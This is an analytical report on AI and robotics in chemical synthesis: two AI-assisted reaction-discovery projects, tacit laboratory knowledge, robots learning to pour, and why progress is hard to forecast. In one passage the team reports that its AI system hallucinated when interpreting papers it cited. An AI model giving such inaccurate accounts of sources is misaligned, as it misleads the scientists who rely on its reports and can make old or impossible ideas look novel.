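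*Искусственный интеллект ускоряет научные открытия*, a shorter Russian-language report, describes the beginning differently. It says the team asked the system to remove a nitrogen atom and join the two fragments, so the system only had to find a way. If that is right, the model contributed less than the first account suggests. The first account is probably more reliable because it is more detailed and quotes the preprint, but even in that account, the team's advice about new reagents pointed the system in a useful direction.

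### Why almost all of the first 384 reactions failed

Chemists tested the products and traced the fault to two incompatible starting ingredients, which were present together in nearly all of the experiments. According to the preprint, quoted by Сизов, neither the people nor the AI system had noticed the incompatibility beforehand, although chemists had reviewed the plan.

The one experiment that worked lacked the troublesome ingredient. The chemists ran several more reactions by hand, then told Gemini and Maria to plan a new set that replaced the ingredient and varied other conditions. This time 37 of 96 attempts succeeded. In one of the last runs, six of seven reactions in the full one-pot form gave the desired change.

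The first round was a poor use of a plate because nearly every well shared the same fault, so varying the other conditions didn't help. Using a substitute for the doubtful ingredient in a quarter of the 384 experiments would have exposed the problem without any further tests. A few trial reactions before the main run would also have exposed it, and a chemist working by hand would probably have started with them because setting up 384 experiments is tedious.

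It is hard to say whether the system could have recovered without help. The one success was a strong clue, and an agent comparing it with the failures might have noticed the missing ingredient. But the chemists diagnosed the problem and told the system what to change. Human help mattered more in this debugging step than in any other part of the project.

The news accounts are vague about how the team identified the products. Сизов doesn't say which tests the chemists ran, or mention NMR or yields. Molecule.one says Maria usually analyses its reactions by LC-MS, which measures the masses of the products. Mass is a good first check for this chemistry because losing the nitrogen and its hydrogen lowers the molecular mass by 15, so dibenzylamine (197) is easy to tell from bibenzyl (182). But mass doesn't show how the carbons are connected, and LC-MS might miss some successes because the nitrogen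 that leaves is often the atom that picks up the charge needed for detection. The 37 successes may therefore not all have given fully identified compounds, or useful amounts of them.

The main claim about the products is that most of them have no exact match in two large catalogues of make-on-demand compounds, one of which is Enamine's REAL. This is of some use to a drug company looking for unexplored molecules. But such catalogues cover only the products of suppliers' established reactions, so almost any new reaction will produce molecules missing from them. A molecule with no exact match could also differ from a catalogued one by only a single methyl group.

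### Everything people did

Neither company calls its project fully autonomous. OpenAI calls its project "near-autonomous" because chemists made important decisions throughout, and the later announcement uses a similar phrase. The table lists the reported interventions.

| Job | Chan–Lam project | Nitrogen-deletion project |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the goal | Chose the reaction class and purpose; wrote the prompts for generating and grading ideas | Asked for new ideas; suggested new reagents; required a one-pot procedure |
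| Steering and selection | Reviewed the best proposals after each of three phases, redirected the model, and chose four to test | Told the system which ingredient to replace |
| Correcting plans | Ruled out one solvent, made smaller changes and gave the final approval | Adjusted the plan for 384 experiments |
| Handling materials | Prepared reagents and consumables; helped with basic laboratory operations | Сизов gives no details |
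| Finding faults | None reported beyond the corrections to the plans | Tested the products and found the incompatible ingredients |
| Reactions by hand | Repeated 14 pairs at ordinary scale | Ran several experiments between the automated rounds |
| Publication | Wrote the paper | Wrote up the results, including the system's mistakes |

These jobs differ greatly in importance. Preparing reagents takes time but little judgement, and a better-equipped laboratory could automate more of it. Choosing four ideas out of thousands takes very little time but may decide whether a project succeeds.

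The solvent correction was small but could have had a large effect. GPT-5.4's plan included dimethyl sulfoxide, a common solvent, which chemists removed because they were concerned it might react with the stronger oxidants used for comparison. If it had, those oxidants would have performed badly for a reason unrelated to the coupling, and TEMPO would have looked better than it was.

OpenAI says that people selected the proposals, reviewed the plans and kept control of the equipment partly to prevent misuse, so some of the listed steps might have gone well without human involvement. Finding out would require running the same project with fewer checks, or sending the model's own first choice straight to the laboratory.

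A comparison with chemists working without AI would be just as informative, but neither project included one. Good chemists given the same machines, 10,080 reactions and three months might also have found a useful additive. The results show that an AI system can make a valuable contribution to a discovery, but not how much faster or better the research went because of it.

The apparent drop in discovery time from three months to one between June and November compares two different measures. The three months cover four proposals, manual repeats and a finished preprint, while the 31 days end with the final results. The automated runs that Сизов describes add up to fewer than 500 reactions, about a twentieth of the number in the earlier project. The newer model may well have been better, but comparing two projects on different chemistry is a poor way to measure that.

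### What other chemists think

Tim Cernak, a medicinal chemist at the University of Michigan quoted by OpenAI, called the Chan–Lam result "a powerful demonstration". He praised the reaction's mild conditions, practical oxidant and range of compatible starting materials. Four outside experts also reviewed the preprint and, according to the companies, considered the finding new and worth publishing.

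The claim to novelty is fairly narrow. Piotr Byrski, Molecule.one's chief executive, told Buntz that TEMPO was "underexplored" in this reaction and had not been broadly tested in it before. The company had searched the literature with a standard chemistry database. Finding that a known probe is useful as an additive is a respectable result of a kind chemists often publish, but it is much less novel than inventing a new kind of reaction.

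The reviewers assessed a document, and the project's own chemists did the 14 manual repeats. OpenAI says the stronger test is whether independent laboratories can reproduce the result and whether chemists find it useful for other molecules. The protocols, tables of conditions and details of the manual experiments are public, so anyone with the chemicals could try the reaction. But Byrski said in June that there was no plan to release the raw plate data, so outsiders can't recalculate the headline averages.

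The sharpest published criticism of the nitrogen-deletion project comes from the team itself, which reports that the AI system not only missed the incompatibility but also hallucinated when interpreting some of the papers it cited. Such errors are especially dangerous when a system chooses its own topic, because a misread paper can make an old idea look new or an impossible one look promising. The team thinks more computing power would fix some of the system's weaknesses, but that other weaknesses require better agents. Сизов quotes no chemist from outside the project and mentions no independent repetition.

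### Why ten thousand reactions are not a synthesis

Both projects developed a reaction. Someone who needs a particular compound has a different problem, and in several ways a harder one.

A chemist developing a reaction wants it to work for many starting materials and can tolerate exceptions. If TEMPO does nothing for 12% of the boronic acids, the results for the other 88% still make a good paper. But a chemist halfway through a synthetic route needs the reaction to work for one particular boronic acid. If that acid is among the 12%, the chemist has to find different conditions or a different route.

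The developer can also switch to a different question. When OAI-M1-01 failed, three other proposals remained. In the nitrogen-deletion project, one success among 384 experiments was enough to guide the next experiments, and the team could continue with whichever starting materials worked. With a fixed target, every step has to work on the compound made in the previous step.

A plate runs hundreds of reactions at once, so Maria could in principle fit 10,080 of them into a week. But the steps of a route have to happen in order, so spare wells don't shorten the synthesis. If each of eight steps needs a night to react and a day for workup, purification and checking, the synthesis takes at least eight days even if nothing goes wrong.

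A screen can also tolerate some mistakes in identification. If the software counts a few wrong isomers as product, the average yield will be slightly off, but the same mistake in a synthetic route can spoil every later step.

Plates can still help a lot with a difficult step. Suppose a chemist has 100 milligrams of an intermediate with a molecular mass of 300. A ten-microlitre reaction at a typical concentration of 0.1 moles per litre uses 0.3 milligrams, so the chemist can test 96 sets of conditions on one plate with about 29 milligrams and keep the other 71 for the real reaction. Someone still has to repeat the best conditions in a flask, as people did by hand for all 14 pairs in the Chan–Lam project.

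## How much of laboratory skill is tacit, and can machines do without it?

Repeating a plate's best conditions in a flask takes skills that written procedures rarely mention. Chemists learn how hard to shake a funnel, or when a solution is ready to crystallise, largely by working beside someone who knows. Philosophers and sociologists call this tacit knowledge. If nobody can put it into words or numbers, software that learns from text may never acquire it, and laboratory robots will still need people.

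### Where the idea comes from

Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who became a philosopher, introduced the idea of tacit knowledge in his 1958 book *Personal Knowledge*. He later summed it up as "we can know more than we can tell". People can, for example, pick out a familiar face in a crowd without being able to explain how they recognise it.

The best-known evidence comes from physics. In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced a new kind of gas laser. Someone who had already built the simplest version could build another in a few days. In *The TEA Set*, the sociologist Harry Collins (1974) studied seven British laboratories that were trying to copy it. Several people had tried to build one from written sources alone, but he found none who had succeeded. The laboratories with working lasers had visited or telephoned a laboratory that already had one, or had hired someone who had worked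 there. Collins later added that advice from a middleman who had never built the laser was not enough.

One missing detail was where to mount a heavy capacitor. Collins told Physics Today that a builder working from the circuit diagram would naturally put it on the bench, but the lead to the top electrode would then be too long for the laser to work. Anyone who had visited another laboratory would build a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

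The experts were sometimes wrong about what mattered. One laboratory gave others the impression that the electrodes needed very precise machining, and one group tried this and failed. Another group filed its electrodes roughly to shape and a third used aluminium banister rail, and both of their lasers worked.

*Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000) describes a slower case. A Moscow group had measured how long sapphire crystals keep vibrating, and for about 20 years nobody in the West matched the results. Physicists at the University of Glasgow did so in 1999 with a Moscow scientist in the room, a year after the two groups began exchanging visits. The crystal had to hang from a silk thread with the right amount of grease on it. The visitor sometimes greased the thread by running it behind his ear, and the Glasgow team discovered that this worked only with some people's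 skin.

Collins defines tacit knowledge as knowledge that scientists can pass on by personal contact but that "cannot be, or has not been," set out in words, diagrams or formulas. Much of the argument about machines depends on whether the knowledge cannot be set out in these forms or just has not been.

### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

In his 2010 book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, Collins distinguishes three kinds.

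Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that somebody could write down but hasn't, perhaps because they want to keep it secret, assume everyone knows it or haven't noticed that it matters. For example, a chemist might always recrystallise a boronic acid before a Suzuki coupling and never think to mention it. A reader who takes the acid straight from an old bottle then gets less product and doesn't know why.

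Somatic tacit knowledge is held in the body. To wash a product, chemists shake its solution with water in a separating funnel, hard enough to mix the two liquids but not so hard that they form an emulsion. Experienced chemists adjust by feel and would struggle to say how much force they use.

Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community. Older papers often tell the reader to work up a reaction "in the usual way", but the usual way varies between laboratories and over time. Chemists also learn from one another how far to trust a reported yield, or when a crude product is clean enough for the next step. According to a review by Taber (2013), Collins thinks this kind of knowledge lets people do things that machines can't, because it depends on understanding a social setting.

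The boundaries between these kinds of tacit knowledge aren't sharp. Taber says the book classes craft knowledge as collective when it spreads between laboratories only through people moving between them. But anyone could have written down where to put the capacitor once they knew that its position mattered.

### What published procedures leave out

Coley compares the recipes AI systems write to a classroom exercise in which children write instructions for a robot to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. If a child writes "put the peanut butter on the bread", a robot that follows this literally might set the closed jar on the loaf.

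Chemical procedures written by people have similar gaps. "Wash with water, dry and concentrate" doesn't specify how much water to use, how many times to wash, which drying agent to add or how warm the final bath should be. A trained reader fills in these details almost without noticing. If 12 unstated choices matter and the reader gets each one right 95% of the time, the chance of getting all 12 right is 54%.

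Authors leave some details out of their papers deliberately. A member of the Canadian laser laboratory told Collins that an article contains enough to prove the result but "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Authors also leave out most of their failures, so a reader can't tell which changes would ruin the reaction. Collins suggests that papers should at least report how many attempts a result took at first and how many it takes now, so that someone who has failed five times would know whether to keep trying.

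The numbered notes in Organic Syntheses supply details that other journals would omit, yet the chemists who check the procedures still struggle to match many of the yields. Because they are trained, they probably lack information about the particular reaction rather than basic bench skill. When they get stuck, they can find out what is missing and add it to the notes. This suggests that much of the missing knowledge is relational, meaning that it could be written down, but a second laboratory is needed to expose it.

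### The case that machines will keep needing people

People can record a detail only once they realise that it might matter. Collins points out that a difficult experiment has an indefinite number of potentially important variables, but a robot's log contains only those that someone chose to measure. For instance, VERID's records didn't show that its pipette tips were pressing against the plastic.

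Research also keeps creating new tacit knowledge. Collins argues that every new experiment goes through a stage in which scientists don't fully understand it and can pass on some of the skill only by working together. Organic synthesis is full of such experiments, because nobody has handled a new intermediate before. A chemist may finish a step before learning enough about the intermediate to program a robot to do the work.

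People also notice things they weren't looking for, such as a stirrer that sounds different or a smell of solvent from a supposedly dry solid. Many of the scientists interviewed for *Beyond the Desk* (2026) doubted that AI could match this kind of judgement. One said AI could help plan parts of an experiment but not the whole, because it couldn't connect the laboratory's different stations.

Translating procedures into code has not removed the need for local knowledge. Liu and colleagues, who built the LC-MS agent, note that putting a written procedure on a machine still takes a lot of engineering for each kind of chemistry. *LabApprentice* (Xu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which AI agents sent 607 protocols to an automated chemistry laboratory. Experts judged only 24.9% of them executable.

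Automation could also erode the skills it still depends on. *Scientists might be reaffirming the relevance of human oversight as AI lands* (Leonel da Silva, Du and Eyal, 2026) applies Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that when machines take over routine work, people still have to deal with the rare failures but no longer get the practice that would prepare them. A chemist who hasn't run a column by hand for five years may not be much help when the robot's column fails.

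### The case that machines can do without it

People who hold the opposing view emphasise the words "has not been" in Collins's definition. They argue that a chemist's touch is mostly a relationship between things that instruments could measure, such as force, temperature and time, and that people don't write it down because they can't read such numbers from their own muscles. A robot can record its movements and its owner can copy the file to another robot, whereas teaching the Glasgow physicists took a year of visits.

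Even people don't always need personal contact. Collins mentions an Australian group that independently repeated the sapphire measurement in 1999, using tungsten wire. He also describes how tacit skills become routine, as scientists learn which details matter or build a "turnkey" machine that makes the skill unnecessary.

Plate systems make manual dexterity much less important in parts of organic chemistry. A chemist makes one catalyst solution and lets a pipetting robot divide it up, instead of weighing a few milligrams of catalyst into each of 96 flasks.

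Chemists have also redesigned reactions to suit machines. In the 1960s Bruce Merrifield made peptides, which are chains of amino acids joined by amide bonds, by attaching the growing chain to insoluble beads. After each coupling he could rinse away the impurities without crystallising anything, and he soon automated the process. In 2015 Martin Burke's group at the University of Illinois did something similar with Suzuki couplings. Their building blocks carry a chemical group that sticks to silica in one solvent and washes off in another, so one purification method works for many intermediates.

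These machines work without the skill of recognizing a good crystal, but each is limited to compatible building blocks. A route that uses other reactions will need other ways of purifying the products. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) finds the same limit in laboratory automation generally, where robots outperform people at many well-defined tasks but most systems remain fixed and highly structured. The argument from substitution is therefore strongest for popular reactions that are worth redesigning, and weakest for an awkward step that a chemist will run only once.

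Even recorded knowledge can be hard to use, which complicates the argument from unrecorded data. In *Notes2Skills*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) turn laboratory notebooks into instructions for AI agents. Notebooks contain doubts and hunches that papers leave out, but a program can easily treat a doubt as an instruction. For example, it might delete a reading because a scientist was unsure whether it was reliable. The team's best set-up scored 0.737 out of 1 at detecting which notes should affect later work. They do not claim to recover expertise that nobody wrote down.

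### Robots that learn from practice

Two projects in 2026 tested whether robots can improve with experience. In LabApprentice, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 controlled a robotic arm and used ordinary equipment, including a balance and a hot plate. Xu and colleagues at the University of Notre Dame gave the model no demonstrations and did not retrain it. The agent saved programs, measurements and written advice that it could consult in the next run. After each step, it recorded the presumed result, then checked it with an instrument or camera.

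One task was to pour equal amounts of water into two dishes. Some water always arrived after the robot decided to stop. In the third run, the agent measured the extra water at about 0.8 grams and saved a rule to stop that much earlier.

| Run | Target per dish | Early-stop rule at the start | Checks passed | Working time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 g | None | 2 of 3 | 48 minutes |
| Second | 3 g | None | 2 of 3 | 48 minutes |
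| Third | 4 g | None | 2 of 3 | 32 minutes |
| Fourth | 4 g | 0.8 g | 3 of 3 | 27 minutes |
| Fifth | 3 g | 0.8 g, later revised to 1.2 g | 3 of 3 | 22 minutes |
| Comparison run with an empty store | 3 g | None | 1 of 3 | 79 minutes |

A person who pours liquids every day also stops early, but probably couldn't say by how many grams. The robot stores that amount as a number in a file that anyone can read. This is good evidence that a physical skill people can't fully put into words can be ordinary data for a machine.

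Across the four repeated tasks, working time fell by 22% to 59%. At least 84% of the saving in each task came from less reasoning and programming, so the robot benefited more from keeping notes than from moving more skilfully. The evidence is thin, since the team ran each condition only once and did not try the notes on another robot.

The agent then combined its programs to have the robot make two samples of a conductive gel from the same mixture. Their conductivities were 0.71 and 1.12 siemens per metre, a difference of 58%, while a gel that people made by hand measured 0.71. All three values are within the published range for similar gels, but that range runs from 0.01 to 2.2, so this was an easy test to pass.

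In *LabEvolver*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) let a different robot arm practise pouring. After 40 attempts, its average error with 20 grams of water was 0.083 grams, compared with 0.133 grams for a hand-tuned controller. The system also made progress with viscous liquids, finding its own settings for sugar solution and olive oil. Across all three liquids, 41 of 43 test pours were within 0.2 grams of the target.

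Pouring is still far less precise than small-scale synthesis requires. A pipette would be much more accurate with most liquids, and it requires no skill at pouring.

LabEvolver also saved advice on adjusting the acidity of a solution. In one entry, the advice for a solution that starts at pH 7.74 is to add about 8 grams of acid, then measure again. In tests with three language models, the saved experience cut the average number of additions from 4.7 to 2.3 and the time from 25 minutes to 13. People designed the robot's basic skills and safety rules, and Wang and colleagues say this may limit how well it adapts to unfamiliar operations and new kinds of failure.

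Both robots could learn quickly because a balance or pH meter measured the result of each attempt immediately. Organic chemists often wait much longer for less informative results. The effect of a damp reagent may only appear the next day, as a poor yield that could have several other causes. Practice also uses up material. Forty attempts at pouring used a little water, but a chemist can't use up 40 portions of an intermediate that took six steps to make. A robot could practise shaking a funnel of cheap solvents while a camera watched for emulsions, although the next real mixture might behave differently. Neither project tried this, or any other part of the workup and purification of an organic product.

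### Writing down an understanding

A robot could also try to explain its results instead of only saving settings that work. *Hypothesis-Driven Autonomous Materials Synthesis with Multimodal LLM Agents* (Takahara, Nishio and colleagues, 2026) describes SynAgent, which does this for thin films of lithium cobalt oxide, a battery material. SynAgent used OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to plan 18 experiments on an automated platform at the University of Tokyo, and could change only the temperature of the surface on which the film grew.

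SynAgent wrote down a prediction before each experiment and revised its written account based on the result. It alternated between temperatures it predicted would work and ones it predicted would fail. It measured success by the ratio of two X-ray diffraction peaks, which is higher in well-ordered films.

The agent first expected about 600 °C to be best, but the film made at that temperature scored only 0.001. It concluded that the best temperature must be lower and tested 700 °C as a likely failure, but that film scored 35.6. Later it predicted a score of 0.2 at 650 °C and got 54.9. By the end, the agent reported that ordered growth began abruptly between 630 and 650 °C, was best up to 690 °C and was somewhat poorer from 700 to 750 °C. The highest score was 61.6, at 670 °C.

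The results supported 15 of the 18 predictions and refuted the three at 600, 700 and 650 °C described above. The score is less impressive than it seems, because a prediction only had to be right about success or failure, and the agent judged this itself. Some later predictions were also easy, such as failure at temperatures far below one that had already failed. The refutations were more useful, because each led to a major revision. An agent that tested only temperatures it expected to work might have missed the best range.

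Other software had already solved the same problem on this platform, so SynAgent's main advance is its written explanation, which another scientist can check. A person who found the best temperature by trial and error might have kept the reasons in their head. However, SynAgent made only one film at each temperature, so the small differences near the optimum could be due to chance.

The experiment provides less evidence about the skill of making the films, because people had already chosen the equipment, gas mixture, pressure, power and deposition time. Any know-how behind those choices was built into the set-up. A new organic reaction would leave many more things undecided, including the solvent, the order of addition and the dryness of the reagents. It might also depend on something the agent could not measure.

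### Can written advice replace a teacher?

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how far novices can get without a teacher. The trial, run by the research organisation Active Site, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. It randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet only and 77 to use both the internet and leading AI models. The participants worked alone on five biology tasks in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They received safety training and a goal for each task, but no protocols or human guidance.

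Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three core tasks. With so few successes, the trial could not rule out a large effect in either direction. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the AI group's completion rate to the internet group's ran from 0.24 to 2.62.

In a commentary published by METR (2026), a co-author of the trial describes the result as a snapshot of AI in mid-2025 and points out that such a trial measures how well people use a model as well as what the model can do. Current models are much more capable, so the result is a poor guide to how much they would help.

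The low completion rates suggest that access to a vast amount of written information isn't enough to make most beginners competent within eight weeks. That is probably true of organic synthesis too, though the trial tested only biology. The rates do not prove that laboratory skill has to pass from person to person, because no group had an experienced teacher and the trial can't show how many more people would have finished with one. A robot that can pipette accurately from the start also has different weaknesses from a human beginner.

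None of these experiments tested collective knowledge, which Collins considers the hardest for machines. Language models have learned from a great deal of chemists' writing and may have picked up some of the community's judgement. But the overoptimistic yield predictions in the Crucible benchmark suggest that they still lack part of it. Their training text mostly covers successful reactions and leaves out many of the failures that chemists hear about from colleagues in the lab.

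## Why is progress in automated laboratory work hard to forecast?

Chemists' unpublished failures are a problem for forecasters as well as for language models. To predict when machines will make compounds unaided, a forecaster needs to know how often they succeed now, and nobody has a good figure. The length of experiments, the way researchers report them and the cost of equipment add to the uncertainty.

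### No trend line to extend

Forecasters like to start from a measurement that many groups have repeated over the years. In computer vision, one such measurement was the share of images in a standard collection that a program labelled correctly. Coley writes that laboratory automation lacks such "clean success metrics". He would judge a laboratory by how much it speeds up learning, not by the number of experiments it runs or the terabytes of data it produces.

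Progress in automated laboratory work is hard to forecast because suitable tests are only starting to appear, and there are too few results to extrapolate a trend. *Labference* (2026) describes one such test, LabDex, which scores laboratory robots on tasks ranging from single skills to complete workflows and gives credit for each skill completed.

Scales of autonomy don't solve the problem, because people can place the same laboratory at very different levels. *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* (2026) cites the A-Lab as an example of its highest level, in which the work runs "entirely independent of human supervision", so the A-Lab has no room left to improve on that scale. Yet Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* reports that the A-Lab's students still get fault alerts at night.

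Progress is hard to forecast partly because current performance is uncertain. Ryu, in *Synthesis AI Part 5*, estimates that computer-planned routes succeed at roughly 50% to 70% of steps, and calls this rate poorly characterised. An eight-step route with no retries would have a 0.4% chance of success at the low end of that range and a 6% chance at the high end, so a forecaster's estimate of current performance could be wrong by a factor of 15.

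### Slow experiments and selective reports

A programmer can test a new version of an agent on thousands of coding problems overnight. *ChemWorld* (2026) points out that in a chemistry laboratory, sample supply, instrument access and the length of each experiment limit how often researchers can repeat a test under matching conditions.

Suppose a team wants to know whether an upgrade has doubled its platform's success rate on eight-step routes from 17% to 34%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level, the team would need to run about 100 routes with each version. If each route takes eight days and they run one at a time, the test would take more than four years, and both versions would be out of date by then. Running routes in parallel saves time but requires more equipment.

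Published reports don't show how often automated syntheses fail, because groups mostly publish what worked. If ten groups each had a 10% chance of completing an impressive unattended synthesis, there would be a 65% chance that at least one would succeed. A reader who saw only the successful group's paper might conclude that the method was reliable.

Accounts of automated laboratory work also often leave out human help. Ryu describes the COVID Moonshot, an open project to find drugs against the coronavirus, in which AI software planned synthesis routes and chemists at contract laboratories modified most of them before carrying them out. Someone who counted only the finished compounds would credit the software with the chemists' corrections. Ryu adds that laboratories rarely record in a structured form whether an AI-planned route worked.

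### Hidden difficulties and expensive hardware

Nobody can list all the unrecorded skills in a procedure before trying to automate it. *Robots Won't Solve Organic Synthesis* (Corin Wagen, 2024) describes two examples from BlogSyn, a short-lived project in which chemists repeated published reactions. One reaction failed until the original author got involved, and the shape of the reaction tube turned out to be critical.

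The other reaction worked only after weeks of argument and changes to almost every condition. One of the original chemists suspected that the starting material was evaporating and settling on the cooler parts of the flask. Boiling solvent could wash it back down, but the solvent also slowed the reaction, so the chemist had to find a balance that would change with the scale. An engineer who estimated the cost of automating either reaction from the published procedure would have missed the main difficulty.

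Hardware adds another kind of uncertainty. A company can copy a better AI model to every customer in a day, but someone has to build, deliver and install each robot. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) considers the speed of production separately from how capable robots become, and its answer depends on how long factories take to build and on the supply of components.

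Forecasting progress in laboratory robotics also requires predicting what investors will fund, which is hard. Carroll (2026), in *For automation the wet lab has an incredibly long tail*, notes that biotechnology has been short of funds since 2022, and that investors and grant-makers find it easier to support large-scale data collection than small, varied projects.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks thinks people often badly mispredict when technologies will arrive because they confuse the time scales of different stages of development. He thinks new research ideas take ten to twenty years to produce solid laboratory demonstrations, after which improvements to the same idea may arrive every six months or so. Language models are in the second stage, but much of laboratory robotics is arguably still in the first, so the pace of model releases is a poor guide to progress in laboratory robotics.

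### Why better reasoning need not speed up chemistry

A ten-day cycle for making and checking a compound might consist of one day of planning, three of waiting for chemicals, three of reactions, two of purification and one of analysis. If an AI system made planning and analysis instant, the cycle would still take eight days, so the laboratory would work only 1.25 times as fast.

When the steps follow one another, the general formula for the gain is

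*S* = Σ *t*ᵢ ÷ Σ (*t*ᵢ / *s*ᵢ)

where *t*ᵢ is the time that step *i* takes now and *s*ᵢ is how many times faster it becomes. If a fraction *f* of the cycle becomes instant and nothing else changes, the gain is 1 / (1 − *f*). Computer scientists know this limit as Amdahl's law. Here *f* is 0.2, so even a perfect planner and analyst can't beat 1.25.

Waiting can take up even more of a real cycle. The company onepot sells compounds that its automated platform makes to order. Tyrin, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *onepot CORE* that the company's first order was for 50 compounds. Twenty were ready after three business days, 40 after seven and all 50 after twelve. Synthesis took one or two days, and the rest of the time was spent waiting for suppliers. Instant synthesis would have cut the time for the last compounds from twelve days to ten at best. The company stopped using several of the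 slow suppliers, and its fastest order, for 30 compounds, took five business days including shipping.

Good reasoning can shorten a project in ways the simple calculation leaves out. A planner that chooses ingredients already in stock shortens the wait for chemicals, and better interpretation of each result could reduce the number of cycles. If a project needed eight cycles of eight days instead of twelve cycles of ten days, it would finish in 64 days instead of 120, almost 1.9 times as fast. The time saved per cycle is easy to calculate, but nobody has good data on how many cycles an AI system avoids.

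The same arithmetic can produce sudden progress. Suppose engineers make each part of the ten-day cycle ten times faster, one part at a time.

| Part made ten times faster | Cycle before | Cycle after | Gain from this change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning and analysis | 10 days | 8.2 days | 1.2-fold |
| Reactions | 8.2 days | 5.5 days | 1.5-fold |
| Purification | 5.5 days | 3.7 days | 1.5-fold |
| Waiting for chemicals | 3.7 days | 1 day | 3.7-fold |

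The last change saves 2.7 days, the same as the faster reactions did, but it speeds up the work by a much larger factor because so little other time is left. If the engineers had started with the chemicals, that change would have sped up the work by a factor of less than 1.4. The figure for reactions is optimistic, since a robot can't shorten a coupling that has to run overnight.

Removing the last job that needs a person can produce another jump. If a chemist who works 40 hours a week has to load the purification machine, every later step has to wait for the chemist. Without that job, the laboratory could run for up to 168 hours a week, 4.2 times as many.

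The success of a long synthesis depends heavily on the reliability of each step. With 80% success per step, a 20-step synthesis has about a 1% chance of working without a repair. At 90% the chance is 12%, and at 99% it is 82%. Someone who counted only finished syntheses might therefore see almost none for years and then many, even though per-step reliability had improved steadily.

### How earlier predictions turned out

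Chemists have promised synthesis machines for decades. *Automated Chemical Synthesis*, an undated blog post from the contract research company Charles River, says that people hailed the technology as the saviour of drug discovery in the 1990s, and that some chemists later considered it a dirty word.

Later predictions are specific enough to check. *Organic synthesis* (Peplow, 2014) covered the race to build a universal synthesis machine, and *Transform chemistry* (Lev-Ari, 2014) reproduces that article's forecasts. A Chemistry World feature, apparently from late 2017, collected several more. Ley (2018), a prominent advocate of machine-assisted synthesis, described what he thought machines would never do. Klavs Jensen (2025), one of the chemical engineers behind MIT's 2019 platform, described the jobs he expected people to keep.

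| Forecaster | Prediction | Score in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Richard Whitby, 2014 | A machine that could make any one of a billion defined small molecules on demand is "entirely feasible" | Nearly right |
| Peter Seeberger, about 2017 | Remote "synthesiser farms", with staff only to restock and maintain them, will be possible in two to three years | Wrong about the date |
| Peter Seeberger, about 2017 | Machines will never replace chemists' thinking and creativity | Looks doubtful |
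| Mimi Hii, about 2017 | Equipment may replace all synthetic chemists in the laboratory in 20 to 50 years | Too early to score |
| Steven Ley, 2018 | Replacing a bench chemist with a machine is "impossible" | Not contradicted so far |
| Corin Wagen, 2024 | Robots alone won't solve organic synthesis, because running reactions is even harder than planning them | Mostly right |
| Klavs Jensen, 2025 | People will remain crucial for setting goals, starting and monitoring runs, and recovering from errors | Right so far, over a short period |

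Whitby's prediction has held up well because it includes the word "defined". Customers can order only the molecules in onepot's catalogue, which lists 3.4 billion. Its builders generated the list by combining purchasable ingredients on paper using seven common reactions, and software then removed the combinations that seemed unlikely to work. The company has made only a tiny fraction of these molecules, and four of the seven reactions were still in beta testing.

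Seeberger expected pooled facilities to come soon and machines never to rival chemists' creativity. So far, the order has been closer to the reverse. Experts consulted for *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026), by the security organisation NTI, said remote laboratories could automate particular workflows but not move flexibly between tasks. Meanwhile, a language model has suggested a useful additive for the Chan–Lam coupling. Chemists helped to steer that work, so it doesn't clearly disprove Seeberger's prediction about creativity, but it does make that prediction look less secure.

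Wagen made the most detailed sceptical case in an essay of September 2024. When he tried a leading route planner on problems from his own laboratory work, it first suggested the sensible ideas that he and his colleagues had already tried without success, then "insane" ones. He expected more trouble with carrying out the routes, which involves many small judgements that even first-year graduate students struggle to learn. He proposed improving the chemistry itself, especially by making reactions more reliable and purification easier.

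His ordering has held up well. In November 2026, AI models planned routes of around 30 steps in about an hour, while laboratory robots were still practising pouring water. He also wrote that it is fairly easy to be good at planning but almost impossible to be great at it. This fits with the professors comparing those routes to the work of early graduate students.

But he may have underrated engineering. The onepot platform purifies its products with a standard chromatography instrument that collects whatever has the right mass, and software chooses the settings for each mixture. This approach required no new kind of reaction, although it works on the small amounts that drug researchers order for testing. The essay's claim is also hard to prove wrong, because he gives no date and accepts that robots with human-level general intelligence might succeed.

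None of the predictions in the table anticipated Kamber's June 2026 report that a general-purpose model with no chemistry-specific fine-tuning had matched the dedicated software for predicting NMR spectra. In the same post, he said work on other skills, such as route planning, was still at the scoping stage. Five months later he published the blind test with twelve complete routes. The ability may have existed before anyone measured it, but that is another reason outsiders find such progress hard to forecast.

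### What forecasters have asked

Public forecasts on automated synthesis are scarce, and the few that exist cover niche topics. In early 2025, the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a protein of at least 400 amino acids in length be* (2025) asked whether a laboratory would use automated chemical synthesis to make a protein that long by the end of 2030. The crowd gave it a 21% chance, when the record was 164 amino acids.

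Going from 164 to 400 amino acids is harder than the lengths suggest, because some chains fail at every coupling. At 99% yield per coupling, about 19% of the chains would reach 164 amino acids intact, but less than 2% would reach 400. The question is well defined, but peptide synthesis is already unusually well suited to automation, so we will learn little about ordinary organic chemistry from the answer.

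A broader question can be too vague to settle. Two commenters on the prediction-market question *Can a neural net do end to end significant chemistry experiments*, which has a deadline of 2040, disagreed more about what the words meant than about chemistry. One argued that automated equipment and automatically written procedures already existed separately, so somebody only had to combine them. The other suggested requiring any significant experiment that a human can do. The first replied that the question would then be about good humanoid robots, or about whether somebody would build an automated set-up for every feasible procedure.

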